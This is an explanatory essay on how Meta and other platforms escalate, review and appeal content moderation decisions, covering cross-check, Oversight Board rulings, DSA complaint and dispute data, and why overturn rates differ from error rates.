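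Removing the post may be the smaller part of the work in cases of child abuse, terrorism and threats to life. American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The DSA requires hosting services to alert the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Investigators of a terrorist group may want to trace its linked accounts before removing any of them, because the first removal warns the people who run the others.

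It is unclear how many people do this work. Meta's entry on disinfocode.eu, a site for reports under the EU's disinformation code, lists about 40,000 people working in safety and security. They include about 15,000 reviewers as well as threat investigators and market specialists, but also product developers.

### Rules that frontline reviewers may not apply

Frontline reviewers enforce most of Meta's rules, a process the company calls enforcement at scale. Others are escalation-only, meaning only specialised teams may apply them. Meta's published standards list these in a section for rules that need "additional information and/or context to enforce". In the *Bullying and Harassment* standard, for example, that section bans targeting private individuals through unwanted pages, groups and events.

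The rule on veiled threats also applies only on escalation. To remove a coded statement, specialists need both a threat signal (such as a call to action or a hint of retaliation) and a context signal (such as local experts' confirmation that violence could follow or a report from the person threatened). Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru* (2025) gives the example of a user who writes that someone "will pay for what they have done, I know where to find you". Specialists would consider the whole post and what they can learn about both people before deciding.

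The case that prompted this explanation began in July 2024, when a member of La Resistencia, a Peruvian group with a record of intimidation and violence, posted a picture of a human rights leader altered, probably with AI, to show blood running down her face. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, a user reported the post, and a frontline reviewer found no violation. That reviewer could not have removed the post as a veiled threat or escalated it to the people who could, because Meta neither instructs nor empowers frontline reviewers to identify violations of escalation-only rules. In its reply, Meta mentions signals that reviewers use to decide whether to escalate a threat, so some threats are escalated, but it does not explain how a veiled one would be.

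Specialists saw the post only after one of Meta's partner organisations reported it. They found that the user had several accounts and disabled this one, which took the post down without anyone ruling on the threat. When the Board chose the case, Meta looked again and concluded that the picture probably meant the woman had "blood on her hands". The Board pointed out that her hands were not in the picture, so a post can still be misread after it reaches specialists.

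Meta says it reserves some rules for specialists because frontline reviewers would apply them inconsistently. It has made this argument about fake celebrity endorsements too. The Oversight Board's May 2025 ruling *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* concerns a video in which an AI imitation of the Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário promoted a gambling app. The video had over 600,000 views and more than 50 users reported it, but no reviewer looked at it until the Board took the case. Meta said only specialists could establish whether a celebrity had really endorsed a product. The Board replied that the sound visibly didn't match Ronaldo's lips, and that a frontline reviewer with a short list of such clues could have removed the video.

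The Board has the better argument here, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 posts contain fake endorsements and 100 contain genuine ones. If specialists are always right but see only 5% of the posts, they leave up 950 fakes. If frontline reviewers judged all 1,100 posts and got one in ten wrong, they would leave up 100 fakes and remove 10 genuine endorsements.

Meta's position is stronger for veiled threats. Suppose 10,000 angry political posts include ten veiled threats. The same reviewers would catch nine but also remove about 1,000 harmless posts. Meta could instead let reviewers escalate suspicious posts without removing them. Specialists would then read about 1,000 posts to find nine threats, which would take a lot of their time but avoid removing harmless posts by mistake.

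As of August 2025, Meta still enforced the celebrity rule only on escalation. Meta's *AI-Manipulated Video Promoting Gambling* (2025) said the company was building face-matching tools that frontline reviewers could use.

### Routes to a specialist

Frontline reviewers can escalate a post when they are unsure how an ordinary rule applies to it. Other routes matter more for escalation-only rules, and some people have better access to those routes than others.

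Trusted Partners are organisations that Meta has chosen to report dangerous content directly to its staff. Meta lists more than 400 of them in 113 countries. The company published these figures in Meta's *Measuring Performance of the Trusted Partner Channel*:

| | April to June 2022 | April to June 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Items reported | over 11,800 | over 49,200 |
| Cases resolved within five days | 69% | 81% |
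| Median time to a final response | 1.02 days | 0.87 days |
| Items referred to the Content Policy team | over 40 | over 600 |

Meta became faster even as its workload quadrupled. But the number of items that took more than five days rose from about 3,700 to 9,300, assuming slow cases contained as many items as fast ones.

Partners gave a less favourable account. The media organisation Internews, itself a Trusted Partner, consulted 23 others for *Safety at Stake* (2023). One had waited "two months plus" for answers about urgent threats, according to PhoneWorld's *Meta Accused of Disregarding Dangerous Content Reports*. Computing's *Meta Trusted Partner Program failing to fulfil core remit* adds that some groups waited as long as ordinary users, and that Meta sometimes did not respond at all. The 23 were a small part of a network of 465, and dissatisfied partners may have been more willing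 to talk. Still, their complaints are compatible with Meta's figures, because a median of about a day doesn't show how long the slowest cases took.

Meta's figures also stop in mid-2024. In March 2026 the Oversight Board reported that many partners found the company less responsive, partly because its internal teams had much less capacity.

A slow response can change which decision is right. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a video of people trying to break into a Haitian police cell to reach a suspected gang member, with a call for a lynching. A Trusted Partner reported it 11 days later, and Meta took another eight days to remove it. The Board agreed that the video broke the rules, but thought Meta should have left it up as newsworthy after such a delay.

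The DSA requires platforms to give priority to notices of illegal content from a different set of organisations, called trusted flaggers. National regulators, not the platforms, appoint these organisations. The priority does not cover posts that break only a platform's own rules, such as a misleading video that is legal but needs a warning label.

Governments can also reach specialists directly. London's Metropolitan Police asked Meta to review every post containing the drill song "Secrets Not Safe", citing the risk of gang violence. In one account's case, Meta removed the song as a veiled threat, and the Oversight Board overturned the decision. The Board also recommended that Meta let users appeal to the Board when a decision is made on escalation, and Meta created a way to do so in 2023.

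Journalists have an informal escalation route because press offices answer questions that may get no reply through reporting forms. Meta's press office, for example, answered the New York Times's questions about five bans.

Celebrities may have a contact at the company or the protection of cross-check, but ordinary people have much less access to escalation, even when a post is about them. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video of a Scottish councillor appearing to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor reported it and then appealed, but no person at Meta reviewed it, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*.

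Finally, Meta can look for problems itself. Its Crisis Policy Protocol lets it assign extra resources and take special measures during a war or similar emergency.

### How a fake war video missed every route

The protocol was active in June 2025, when Israel and Iran were exchanging attacks. On 15 June, a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings, captioned as live footage from Haifa, Israel. The page had 161,000 followers, and the video received more than 700,000 views.

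The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* found that the video should have carried a "High Risk AI" label, which warns users about realistic fakes on important public matters. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply that label. The post had several chances to reach them or to get a warning in some other way:

| Route | What happened |
|---|---|
| User reports | Six users made nine reports, but software did not prioritise the post for human review |
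| Misinformation classifier | It sent the post to outside fact-checkers the same day, but they never rated it |
| Existing fact-check | Agence France-Presse had debunked a very similar video, but no rating carried over |
| Trusted Partners | None reported it |
| Crisis protocol | It did not change the automated systems or their thresholds |
| Appeal within Meta | The post stayed up |
| Oversight Board | Meta's policy teams examined the post after the Board chose the case |

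The reports stalled at the first tier before anyone had opened the post, and a frontline reviewer could not have applied the label anyway. The classifier did flag the post, but it sent the post to fact-checkers, who had more material than they could review, and did not alert the policy teams. A "false" rating from the fact-checkers would have reduced the post's reach.

When those teams finally saw the video, they decided it was too late for a label to be useful. The Board disagreed, and its questions about the page, which had been eligible to earn money through Facebook, led Meta to investigate the people running it. Meta disabled three administrators' accounts for offences that included misrepresenting identity and faking engagement. This removed the page and settled a case that reviewing the video had not.

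A simple trigger might have helped. If Meta had sent specialists every post with at least 100,000 views and reports from five or more users, they would have seen the Haifa video and the fake Ronaldo post. They would still have missed the Peruvian threat, which had about 1,000 views, and the fake councillor, whose video and accompanying album had just over 5,000. Cases like these reach specialists only if someone at a lower tier recognises the danger.

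The Board asked Meta for clearer ways for software and frontline reviewers to send content to the labelling teams. According to Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, Meta replied on 8 May 2026 that it was assessing whether more frequent labelling was feasible.

### How rulings return to lower tiers

One specialist decision can settle thousands of later cases if it reaches the people and software in the lower tiers. It may become written guidance, an example for reviewers or an entry in a hash bank. Meta also has experts assess false claims before a predictable event, such as an election, so that lower tiers can act on these "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims" when they appear. Mansour, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, considers this a partial step because it does not cover crises that Meta fails to predict.

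Written guidance can get lost. In 2017 Facebook's policy staff decided that users could discuss the prison conditions of people it classed as dangerous, partly because of the debate about Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed Kurdish militant leader. The Verge Today reported that the company failed to transfer this guidance to a new review system in 2018 and noticed only when a user appealed to the Oversight Board. The guidance had never been public, so users could not point out that it was missing. Language is another obstacle to applying guidance. In a ruling on derogatory terms, the Board noted that Meta's internal guidance existed only in English. Meta replied that all its moderators were fluent in English.

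Matching posts against a bank is faster, but bank entries can be wrong, as the one for the Colombian cartoon was. After an attack on a Nigerian church, Meta wrongly added a video to its "escalations bank" and then removed a user's post that matched it. In *Video after Nigeria church attack* (2023), the Oversight Board told Meta to restore posts it had removed by mistake and reverse the resulting penalties.

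Matching can also be too narrow. The Haifa video may not have been matched to the earlier fact-check because someone had added text to the picture. Weeks later the Board found several unlabeled versions of the video on Meta's platforms. In the Ronaldo case, Meta had disabled an advertisement made from the post, but this did not trigger a review of the post itself.

Lower tiers also need to know how often specialists are wrong and how many cases never reach the specialists. Meta does not track how many posts it reviews as possible veiled threats. After the Peru ruling, it agreed to study samples of posts that staff had escalated for this reason. The samples could reveal misreadings like the one in Peru, but not threats that nobody escalated.

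## Special review for prominent accounts, and decisions by executives

Few flagged posts reach a specialist, but Meta guarantees that a specialist will review posts from certain accounts before it removes them. It does this through a system called cross-check, which began in 2013. Cross-check now also gives some posts from ordinary users an extra review, but Meta does not guarantee those users one.

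### From a flag to a decision

Suppose that a famous singer shares the shopkeeper's photograph with the same caption, and that the singer's account is on one of Meta's lists. A classifier flags the slur. The Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in December 2022, describes what would happen next:

1. Software checks whether the account is exempt from the rule in question. Meta calls these exemptions "technical corrections". They blocked about a thousand penalties a day, and Meta said it used them mainly for spam and impersonation.
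2. If there is no exemption, Meta pauses the penalty. The post stays fully visible, and people can like and share it.
3. A regional team that knows the language and the country reviews the post.
4. If the regional team finds a violation, the post goes to the Early Response Team, the first people with the power to remove it. They can apply escalation-only rules and make exceptions for newsworthy posts. They may not know the language, so they rely on the regional team's translations and notes.
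5. In difficult or risky cases, the Early Response Team can bring in policy experts, lawyers, press officers and public-policy staff, who deal with governments. It can also pass the decision to the company's senior leaders.

A post can go through five reviews, counting the original flag. If any reviewer finds no violation, the process ends and the post stays up.

This rule strongly favours the person who posted. Suppose each reviewer independently misjudges one post in ten, and two further reviewers must both agree before a post is removed. A harmless post comes down only if both reviewers are wrong, which happens 1% of the time. A post that breaks a rule stays up if either reviewer is wrong, which happens 19% of the time. With four further reviewers, the figures are 0.01% and 34%.

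### Listed accounts and selected posts

According to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*, about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages, were on the cross-check lists in October 2021. They included politicians, government bodies, publishers, valuable advertisers, human rights defenders and people caught up in major news events. Until September 2020, most Meta employees could add an account to the lists.

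The other way into cross-check depends mainly on the post. Meta introduced this route in 2021 and extended it to all users in early 2022. Software called the cross-check ranker prioritizes flagged posts based on how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong and how many people will probably see the post. The sensitivity of the account also counts, so prominence still helps. The shopkeeper's post could qualify, but her small audience would count against it.

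The two routes worked very differently in 2022:

| | Listed accounts | Posts chosen by the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Further human review | Guaranteed | Only if reviewers have time |
| Usual reviewers | Regional team, then Early Response Team | Contractors or regional team |
| While nobody has reviewed the post | It stays up | It stays up for two to four days, then Meta applies the original penalty |
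| Share of flags overturned | 30% to 90%, depending on the period | About 80% in February, 70% from March to May |

Regional teams had to review listed accounts first, so many of the posts chosen by the ranker expired before anyone reviewed them. If 1,000 posts expired, and 70% of them were harmless, Meta wrongly penalised 700 posts that its own software had selected for review. The real share may have been lower, because reviewers probably saw the posts most likely to be harmless first.

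### What the 2021 leak revealed

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, using internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen, that cross-check had covered at least 5.8 million users in 2020. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that posts Meta would otherwise have taken down had received billions of views. An internal review from 2019, quoted in Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, called the favouritism "not publicly defensible" and said the favoured users could break the rules "without any consequences".

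The Brazilian footballer Neymar, whose account received special review, posted intimate images of another person without consent. The posts stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told the Oversight Board that the normal penalty was to disable the account, but that it had only removed the posts. It later signed a deal with Neymar to stream games on Facebook.

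The Board had asked about cross-check earlier in 2021, while reviewing Donald Trump's suspension. After the Journal's report, the Board called on Facebook to be more open about the system, and the company soon asked the Board for a formal opinion. In October the Board accepted the request and said that Facebook had not been "fully forthcoming" in its answers about cross-check.

### The Board's opinion

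The resulting opinion took more than a year. Meta fully answered 58 of the Board's 74 questions and refused to say who was on the lists.

Decisions about posts from listed accounts took more than five days on average. They averaged about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one took 222 days. Meta said that most views come while a post is new, so removing it after five days prevents few of them.

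Meta had presented cross-check as protection for people such as journalists in war zones. The Board concluded, on strong evidence, that the system was built more directly around business concerns. An account could qualify through the revenue it brought in. Meta also rated accounts partly by how senior an executive would have to deal with the fallout from a mistake, and the highest rating corresponded to the chief executive or chief operating officer. It had a team to make sure eligible government officials were on the lists, but no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada, where Meta earns the most per user, had 9% of Facebook's monthly users but accounted for 42% of the posts in list-based review.

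Meta measured success by the overturn rate, the share of flags that cross-check reversed. It did not show the Board that it tracked whether those reversals were correct. A reviewer who wrongly cleared a celebrity's post would have raised the rate and made the system look better.

The Board made 32 recommendations. It wanted Meta to:

- separate accounts protected for human rights reasons from those protected for business reasons
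- publish the criteria for the lists and let people apply
- label the accounts of politicians, state bodies and business partners that receive protection
- remove accounts from the lists if they keep breaking the rules
- hide severe violations during review
- hire enough reviewers to end the backlog
- publish figures on delays and errors

### Does a large audience justify leaving a post up?

Meta defends special review by arguing that wrongly removing a widely read post does more harm, because it also deprives followers of something they wanted to read. If the post is a journalist's report from a war zone, hiding it for 12 days is almost as bad as deleting it. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, told the Board that such a system was valuable and arguably necessary, but needed far more transparency.

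The argument is sound, but it leaves out that a large audience also makes a violation more harmful. Suppose the harms are the ones used earlier for the two thresholds, 10 for leaving up a violation and 5 for removing a harmless post. While a post waits for review, leaving it visible does less expected harm if the probability of a violation is below 5/(10 + 5), or one third. If the audience is a thousand times larger, both harms rise a thousandfold and the cut-off is still one third. A large audience is therefore a good reason to review a post quickly and carefully, but not to leave it up in the meantime.

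Overturn rates are more useful for deciding whether to leave flagged posts up during review. When reviewers clear 80% of flagged posts, the probability of a violation is about 20%, and leaving the posts up makes sense. When they clear only 30%, the probability is 70%, and Meta should hide the posts until they are reviewed. The cut-off for hiding posts also depends on severity, and falls to about 5% if a missed violation does 100 units of harm, as it might for intimate images.

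Meta also told the Board that it prefers to leave posts up because of the "perception of censorship". That perception harms Meta, but the harm is greater when Meta removes a senator's post than when it removes a shopkeeper's, and it has little to do with how much the public loses from the removal.

### What Meta changed

In its March 2023 reply, Meta promised to carry out 11 of the recommendations fully and 15 partly. It rejected five and was still considering one. It would not label protected accounts, because it thought this would attract hackers and people trying to exploit the system, and it rejected public applications for similar reasons. It also declined to publish how many views violating posts received during the extra review. It said it already removed some posts with extremely severe violations before the review had finished.

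The clearest improvement was in speed. According to the Oversight Board's *Q2 2023 Transparency Report*, Meta cleared the backlog for listed accounts and cut resolution time by 96% for 90% of cases, compared with the second half of 2022. With that reduction, a five-day case would take about five hours. The figure excludes the slowest tenth of cases, which would include any as long as the 222-day case. The Board also reported that Meta had cut its list of exemptions by more than half.

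Meta has since put more money into a different safeguard, Dynamic Multi Review, according to Turner's *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (2025). It sends a case back to more reviewers and goes with the majority, whereas cross-check lets one reviewer save a post. If three independent reviewers are each wrong one time in ten, the majority wrongly removes 2.8% of harmless posts and wrongly leaves up 2.8% of violating ones, compared with 1% and 19% in the earlier example. Dynamic Multi Review also doesn't depend on who posted.

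Progress on the lists has been slower. In 2023 Meta said it would separate business accounts from human rights accounts where possible, but in March 2026 it was still "assessing feasibility". By then, specialists from outside its public-policy teams had begun checking the list of politicians and government bodies, and automated checks flagged some listed accounts for removal if they often broke the rules. Meta could also calculate many of the figures the Board had asked for, but it was still validating them and had not decided how to publish them. More than three years after the opinion, outsiders still could not tell whether cross-check made Meta's decisions more accurate.

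### When executives decide

In the last stage of cross-check, senior leaders make the decision. Executives can also step in without cross-check, often after a public controversy. Their interventions in four well-documented disputes had very different results.

In 2016 Facebook removed a Norwegian writer's post containing "napalm girl", the 1972 photograph of a naked nine-year-old girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam, under its rule against images of naked children. The newspaper Aftenposten protested on its front page, and Facebook deleted a copy posted by Norway's prime minister, Erna Solberg. Facebook first defended the rule, saying it was hard to allow one such picture and ban others. It then reversed its decision, citing the photograph's historical importance, and its chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, wrote to Solberg acknowledging that the company did not always get these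 decisions right.

No frontline reviewer could have made that exception. The following month, Facebook announced that it would allow more posts that were newsworthy or important to the public, even if they broke its rules. The intervention therefore helped other users too, but it took pressure from a national newspaper and a prime minister.

**Hate speech in India.** In August 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook staff had concluded that T. Raja Singh, a politician from India's ruling party, should lose his account over anti-Muslim posts. Ankhi Das, Facebook's head of public policy in India, opposed applying the hate speech rules to him. According to the Journal, she told staff that punishing politicians from the ruling party would damage the company's business in the country. Facebook confirmed that she had raised the political consequences, but said her view was not the only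 factor. It banned Singh in September, and Das left the company in October.

Das's job included maintaining good relations with the government, so she had a conflict of interest. Knowledge of local politics can still improve a decision, for instance when a ban is likely to provoke violence. The Board later recommended that the cross-check team reviewing posts of public importance not report to public-policy staff, which is a sensible way to reduce the conflict. Meta replied that its operations teams already had a separate reporting line and that public policy was only one of several teams they consulted. It acknowledged that every team ultimately answers to the same leadership.

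**Hunter Biden's laptop.** In October 2020, three weeks before the American presidential election, the New York Post published a story based on emails from a laptop said to belong to Joe Biden's son. Twitter blocked links to the story under its rule against hacked material and locked the newspaper's account. Vijaya Gadde, Twitter's head of legal and policy, played a leading part in the decision. Yoel Roth, then head of site integrity, told Congress in 2023 that he had thought at the time that Twitter should not block the story.

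The chief executive, Jack Dorsey, called blocking the links without explanation unacceptable. Within about a day, Gadde narrowed the rule to material shared by hackers or people working with them. The Post's account stayed locked for two weeks because Twitter at first insisted that the newspaper delete its original tweets. Senior staff both made and corrected the mistake, and the correction became a general rule. Escalation had moved the decision to people with more authority than the specialists but no better evidence about where the emails came from.

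**Donald Trump's suspensions.** After Trump's supporters attacked the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would suspend him indefinitely, saying the risk of letting him post was too great. Twitter banned him permanently on 8 January, citing the risk of further violence. Internal messages published in 2022 show that Twitter staff had at first found no violation in his latest tweets. Gadde then asked whether one of them might be coded incitement, and Twitter's leaders decided on a ban. Dorsey later defended the decision but called it a dangerous precedent.

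A reviewer looking at the tweets alone would probably have left them up, but the executives could also consider the attack and how Trump's followers might read his words. Their discretion also made the outcome depend on who ran the company. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and restored the account that November after polling users. Meta let Trump back in early 2023 and agreed in January 2025 to pay $25 million to settle his lawsuit over the suspension.

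That same month Zuckerberg announced the looser rules on immigration and gender. Reuters' *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported the Board's complaint that Meta had acted "hastily, in a departure from regular procedure", shortly before Trump returned to office. The timing does not prove a political motive, and Zuckerberg said he wanted to reduce mistakes and restore free expression. An executive who rewrites a rule affects far more people than one who allows a single photograph, because reviewers and software then apply the new rule to everyone's posts. The new rules were already in force when the Board asked Meta to assess their possible harm.

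## Appeals as a way of finding errors

Most people whose posts are removed are not on a cross-check list and cannot reach an executive, but they can appeal. A successful appeal usually exposes a mistake that the platform would otherwise have left uncorrected. Platforms also publish their overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that they reverse, which can differ greatly from their error rate.

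### From notice to restoration

In the EU, when Facebook removes the shopkeeper's post, it must tell her that she can complain to the company, go to an independent dispute body or go to court, according to Eder, Russo and colleagues in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. If she complains to the company, her post gets a second review.

Article 20 of the DSA, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, sets rules for that review. If the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the post broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. Whatever it decides, the platform must give its reasons and mention the outside bodies. If the shopkeeper wins, her post goes back up, and the platform should cancel any strike that came with the removal. Other people's copies may stay down, as they did with the Colombian cartoon.

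The law is less clear about who has to reread the post. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". A reviewer who reads every appeal plainly satisfies this rule, but it is unclear whether checking a sample of a language model's verdicts, or approving them in bulk, is enough. In January 2026, the European Parliament question *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) asked the European Commission how it enforces the rule.

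A second reviewer who has only the photograph and the caption may well repeat the first one's mistake. The shopkeeper could settle the matter by explaining in one sentence that the shutter is hers and that she was being bitter, but until now Facebook has apparently given her nowhere to write it.

### The missing text box

In October 2025, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*. Among other complaints, the preliminary finding was that the appeal systems on Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain why they disagreed with a decision or supply evidence, according to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. Ireland's media regulator had passed dozens of users' complaints to the investigators. Meta denied breaching the Digital Services Act, saying it had changed its reporting and appeal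 tools since the law took effect and was confident that they complied.

The Commission accepted Meta's binding promises of November 2026 without reaching a final decision on who was right, which spared the company a possible fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026) reports that users who appeal will get a text box and be able to attach up to three files. Reporting illegal content will take two clicks, down from between 11 and 20, and users will choose from a list of common categories instead of having to give a legal explanation.

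Meta has four months to make the changes. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If Meta takes all four months, users will have waited almost three years for the text box.

The explanation will make a difference only if someone reads it. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) suggests that automation may be responsible for both Meta's wrongful account bans and its handling of complaints about them. Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, told her that Meta should explain who will examine the new evidence and how much of that work software will do. Dimitratou also wants deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing the case did not mean it had found that Meta now follows all the rules on reporting.

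### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, and 100 of the removals are wrong. Of the 100 users whose posts were wrongly removed, 30% appeal. Of the other 900, who did break a rule, 5% appeal. The platform therefore receives 30 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If its appeal reviewers never make a mistake, they reverse 30 of the 75 decisions, an overturn rate of 40%.

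The true error rate is 10%, so the 40% overturn rate overstates it by a factor of four. Appeals also miss most of the platform's mistakes, since 70 of the 100 wrongful removals remain because those users never appealed.

Other changes move the overturn rate in ways that are hard to interpret:

| What changes | Wrongful removals | Appeals | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrongful removals left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
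| Nothing | 100 | 75 | 30 | 40% | 70 |
| The platform makes twice as many mistakes | 200 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 140 |
| Rule-breakers appeal twice as often | 100 | 120 | 30 | 25% | 70 |
| Everyone appeals twice as often | 100 | 150 | 60 | 40% | 40 |

When rule-breakers appeal more, the platform appears to improve, although its decisions are no better or worse than before. When everyone appeals more, the overturn rate stays at 40%, but the platform corrects twice as many mistakes. Meta's text box could have any of these effects on its appeals, so a change in its overturn rate next year will be hard to interpret.

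The general formula is short. Let *e* be the share of removals that are wrong, *a* the share of wronged users who appeal and *b* the share of other users who do. With perfect appeal reviewers,

overturn rate = *ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*).

If the two groups are equally likely to appeal, *a* and *b* cancel out and the overturn rate equals the error rate. Otherwise, calculating *e* from the overturn rate requires the ratio of *a* to *b*. The platform can't learn that ratio from appeals alone, so it also has to check some of the removals that nobody appealed.

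Appeal reviewers also make mistakes, and these mistakes barely change the overturn rate. If reviewers misjudge one case in ten, they restore 27 of the 30 harmless posts and four or five of the 45 that broke a rule. The overturn rate rises from 40% to about 42%, which looks slightly better for users, even though three of them had harmless posts removed and then wrongly lost their appeals.

Appeals are even more limited as a way of finding rule-breaking posts that the platform missed. Users usually notice when their own post is removed, but a rule-breaking post that stays up leads to an appeal only if somebody reports it, the platform rejects the report and that person contests the decision. Suppose that 1,000 rule-breaking posts are up and users report 100 of them. The platform removes 60 and wrongly leaves 40. If users appeal a quarter of those 40 decisions and win every time, the overturn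 rate is 100%, but 930 of the posts are still up. Because these appeals depend on users reporting posts first, the two-click reporting form is at least as important as the text box. The Commission believed that many users had been giving up partway through the old reporting form.

### What the platforms report

By February 2026, users had challenged 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and platforms had reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of these corrections would probably not have happened without a right to complain.

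Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, adds up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Those that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed 17.7 million decisions, or 39.1%. The rate differed enormously between services:

| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
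| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |

Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes, so they are missing from the 39.1%.

Maynard describes the reversal rate as the closest thing the DSA offers to a "self-graded error rate". That description is loose, because under the formula the error rate also depends on how likely wronged users are to complain. If TikTok's wronged users were no more likely to complain than anyone else, its 46.2% reversal rate would mean that 46% of its decisions were wrong. If they were six times as likely, as in the example, about 13% of decisions would be wrong, and if they were 20 times as likely, about 4%. Nobody outside TikTok knows which estimate is closest, and all three assume that TikTok's second reviews are right.

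The ranking of platforms is no more reliable. YouTube's 9.6% reversal rate may mean that it makes few mistakes, that its second reviewers tend to side with the first, or that it receives many unfounded complaints. There is some evidence for the last explanation, as YouTube issued about 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in those six months, more than 90% of all such suspensions on the very large platforms. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded, so this doesn't rule out the other explanations. Maynard also warns that services define a complaint differently.

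An overturn rate is more useful for tracking one platform over time, provided that users' appeal habits stay much the same. YouTube's reinstatement rate in 2020 was informative partly because the share of removals that users appealed hardly changed.

### Taking the dispute outside

Article 21 of the DSA lets users take a dispute to a body that a national regulator has certified. The conditions for certification include independence from both platforms and users, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, and users pay a nominal fee or nothing, according to *Out-of-court dispute settlement body* by CTU, the Czech regulator. The platform may have to pay a reasonable fee.

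Article 21 requires platforms to engage with the process in good faith, but it gives the bodies no power to impose a binding settlement. Users can still go to court at any stage.

Eder and colleagues count nine certified bodies in eight countries. Maynard found that only 14,989 disputes reached them in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. Of the 7,770 disputes that ended in a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard leaves open whether this was because stronger cases are more likely to get this far or because platforms are too lenient with themselves. Another reason may be that nobody looked at the post in many of these cases, judging by the records of Appeals Centre Europe, a body based in Ireland.

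### Decisions without the post

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 covers disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest. The Centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It first asks the platform for the post. Its staff then judge whether the platform followed its own rules, including any exceptions. If the platform does not send the post within 30 days, the Centre may decide in the user's favour by default.

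It made more than 10,200 decisions in the year, of which 7,378 were defaults. In the 2,907 cases where its staff reviewed the content, they overturned 1,714 platform decisions and upheld 1,193, so the platforms lost 59% of the time. Counting the defaults would raise that to 88%, but a default is evidence that a platform failed to supply a post, not evidence of whether the post broke a rule.

The share of cases that the Centre could review depended heavily on the kind of dispute:

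| What the user challenged | Eligible disputes | Decisions after review | Overturned after review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A post left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| A post removed | around 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| An account suspended | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre can follow the user's link to a post that is still online, but only the platform can supply one that has been deleted. For suspended accounts, the Centre asks for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find it, or sent only the user's profile description. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible suspension disputes on Facebook and Instagram. The outside check was weakest for account suspensions, which are probably the decisions users care about most.

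Some of the early difficulty was legal. YouTube told Courthouse News that it would not share users' data until it had an agreement protecting their privacy. It has since signed one and sent the Centre a first set of posts.

### Hate speech that stayed up

The largest group of reviewed cases concerned posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. The Centre overturned 70% of those decisions:

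| Platform | Reviewed | Overturned | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TikTok | 291 | 242 | 83% |
| Instagram | 565 | 418 | 74% |
| Facebook | 385 | 235 | 61% |
| YouTube | 192 | 111 | 58% |
| All four | 1,433 | 1,006 | 70% |

The gap between TikTok and YouTube is much too wide to be due to chance in samples of this size, but it could reflect who submitted the cases. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up, roughly half of the total. These groups know the rules and presumably choose cases they expect to win. The Centre sided with the Slovak group, digiQ, in 84% of its reviewed cases and with the Polish group, the "Never Again" Association, in 64%. If one group had focused on TikTok and another on YouTube, that alone could have produced much of the difference between the platforms.

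The 70% therefore shows that people who know what to look for easily found about 1,000 posts that, in the Centre's view, broke the platforms' own rules but stayed up after being reported. It is not the share of all hate speech reports that platforms get wrong. Most of digiQ's cases were in Slovak, and either automated filters had missed the posts or the platforms had not assessed them at all. A random sample of reports might contain too few Slovak posts to reveal this weakness.

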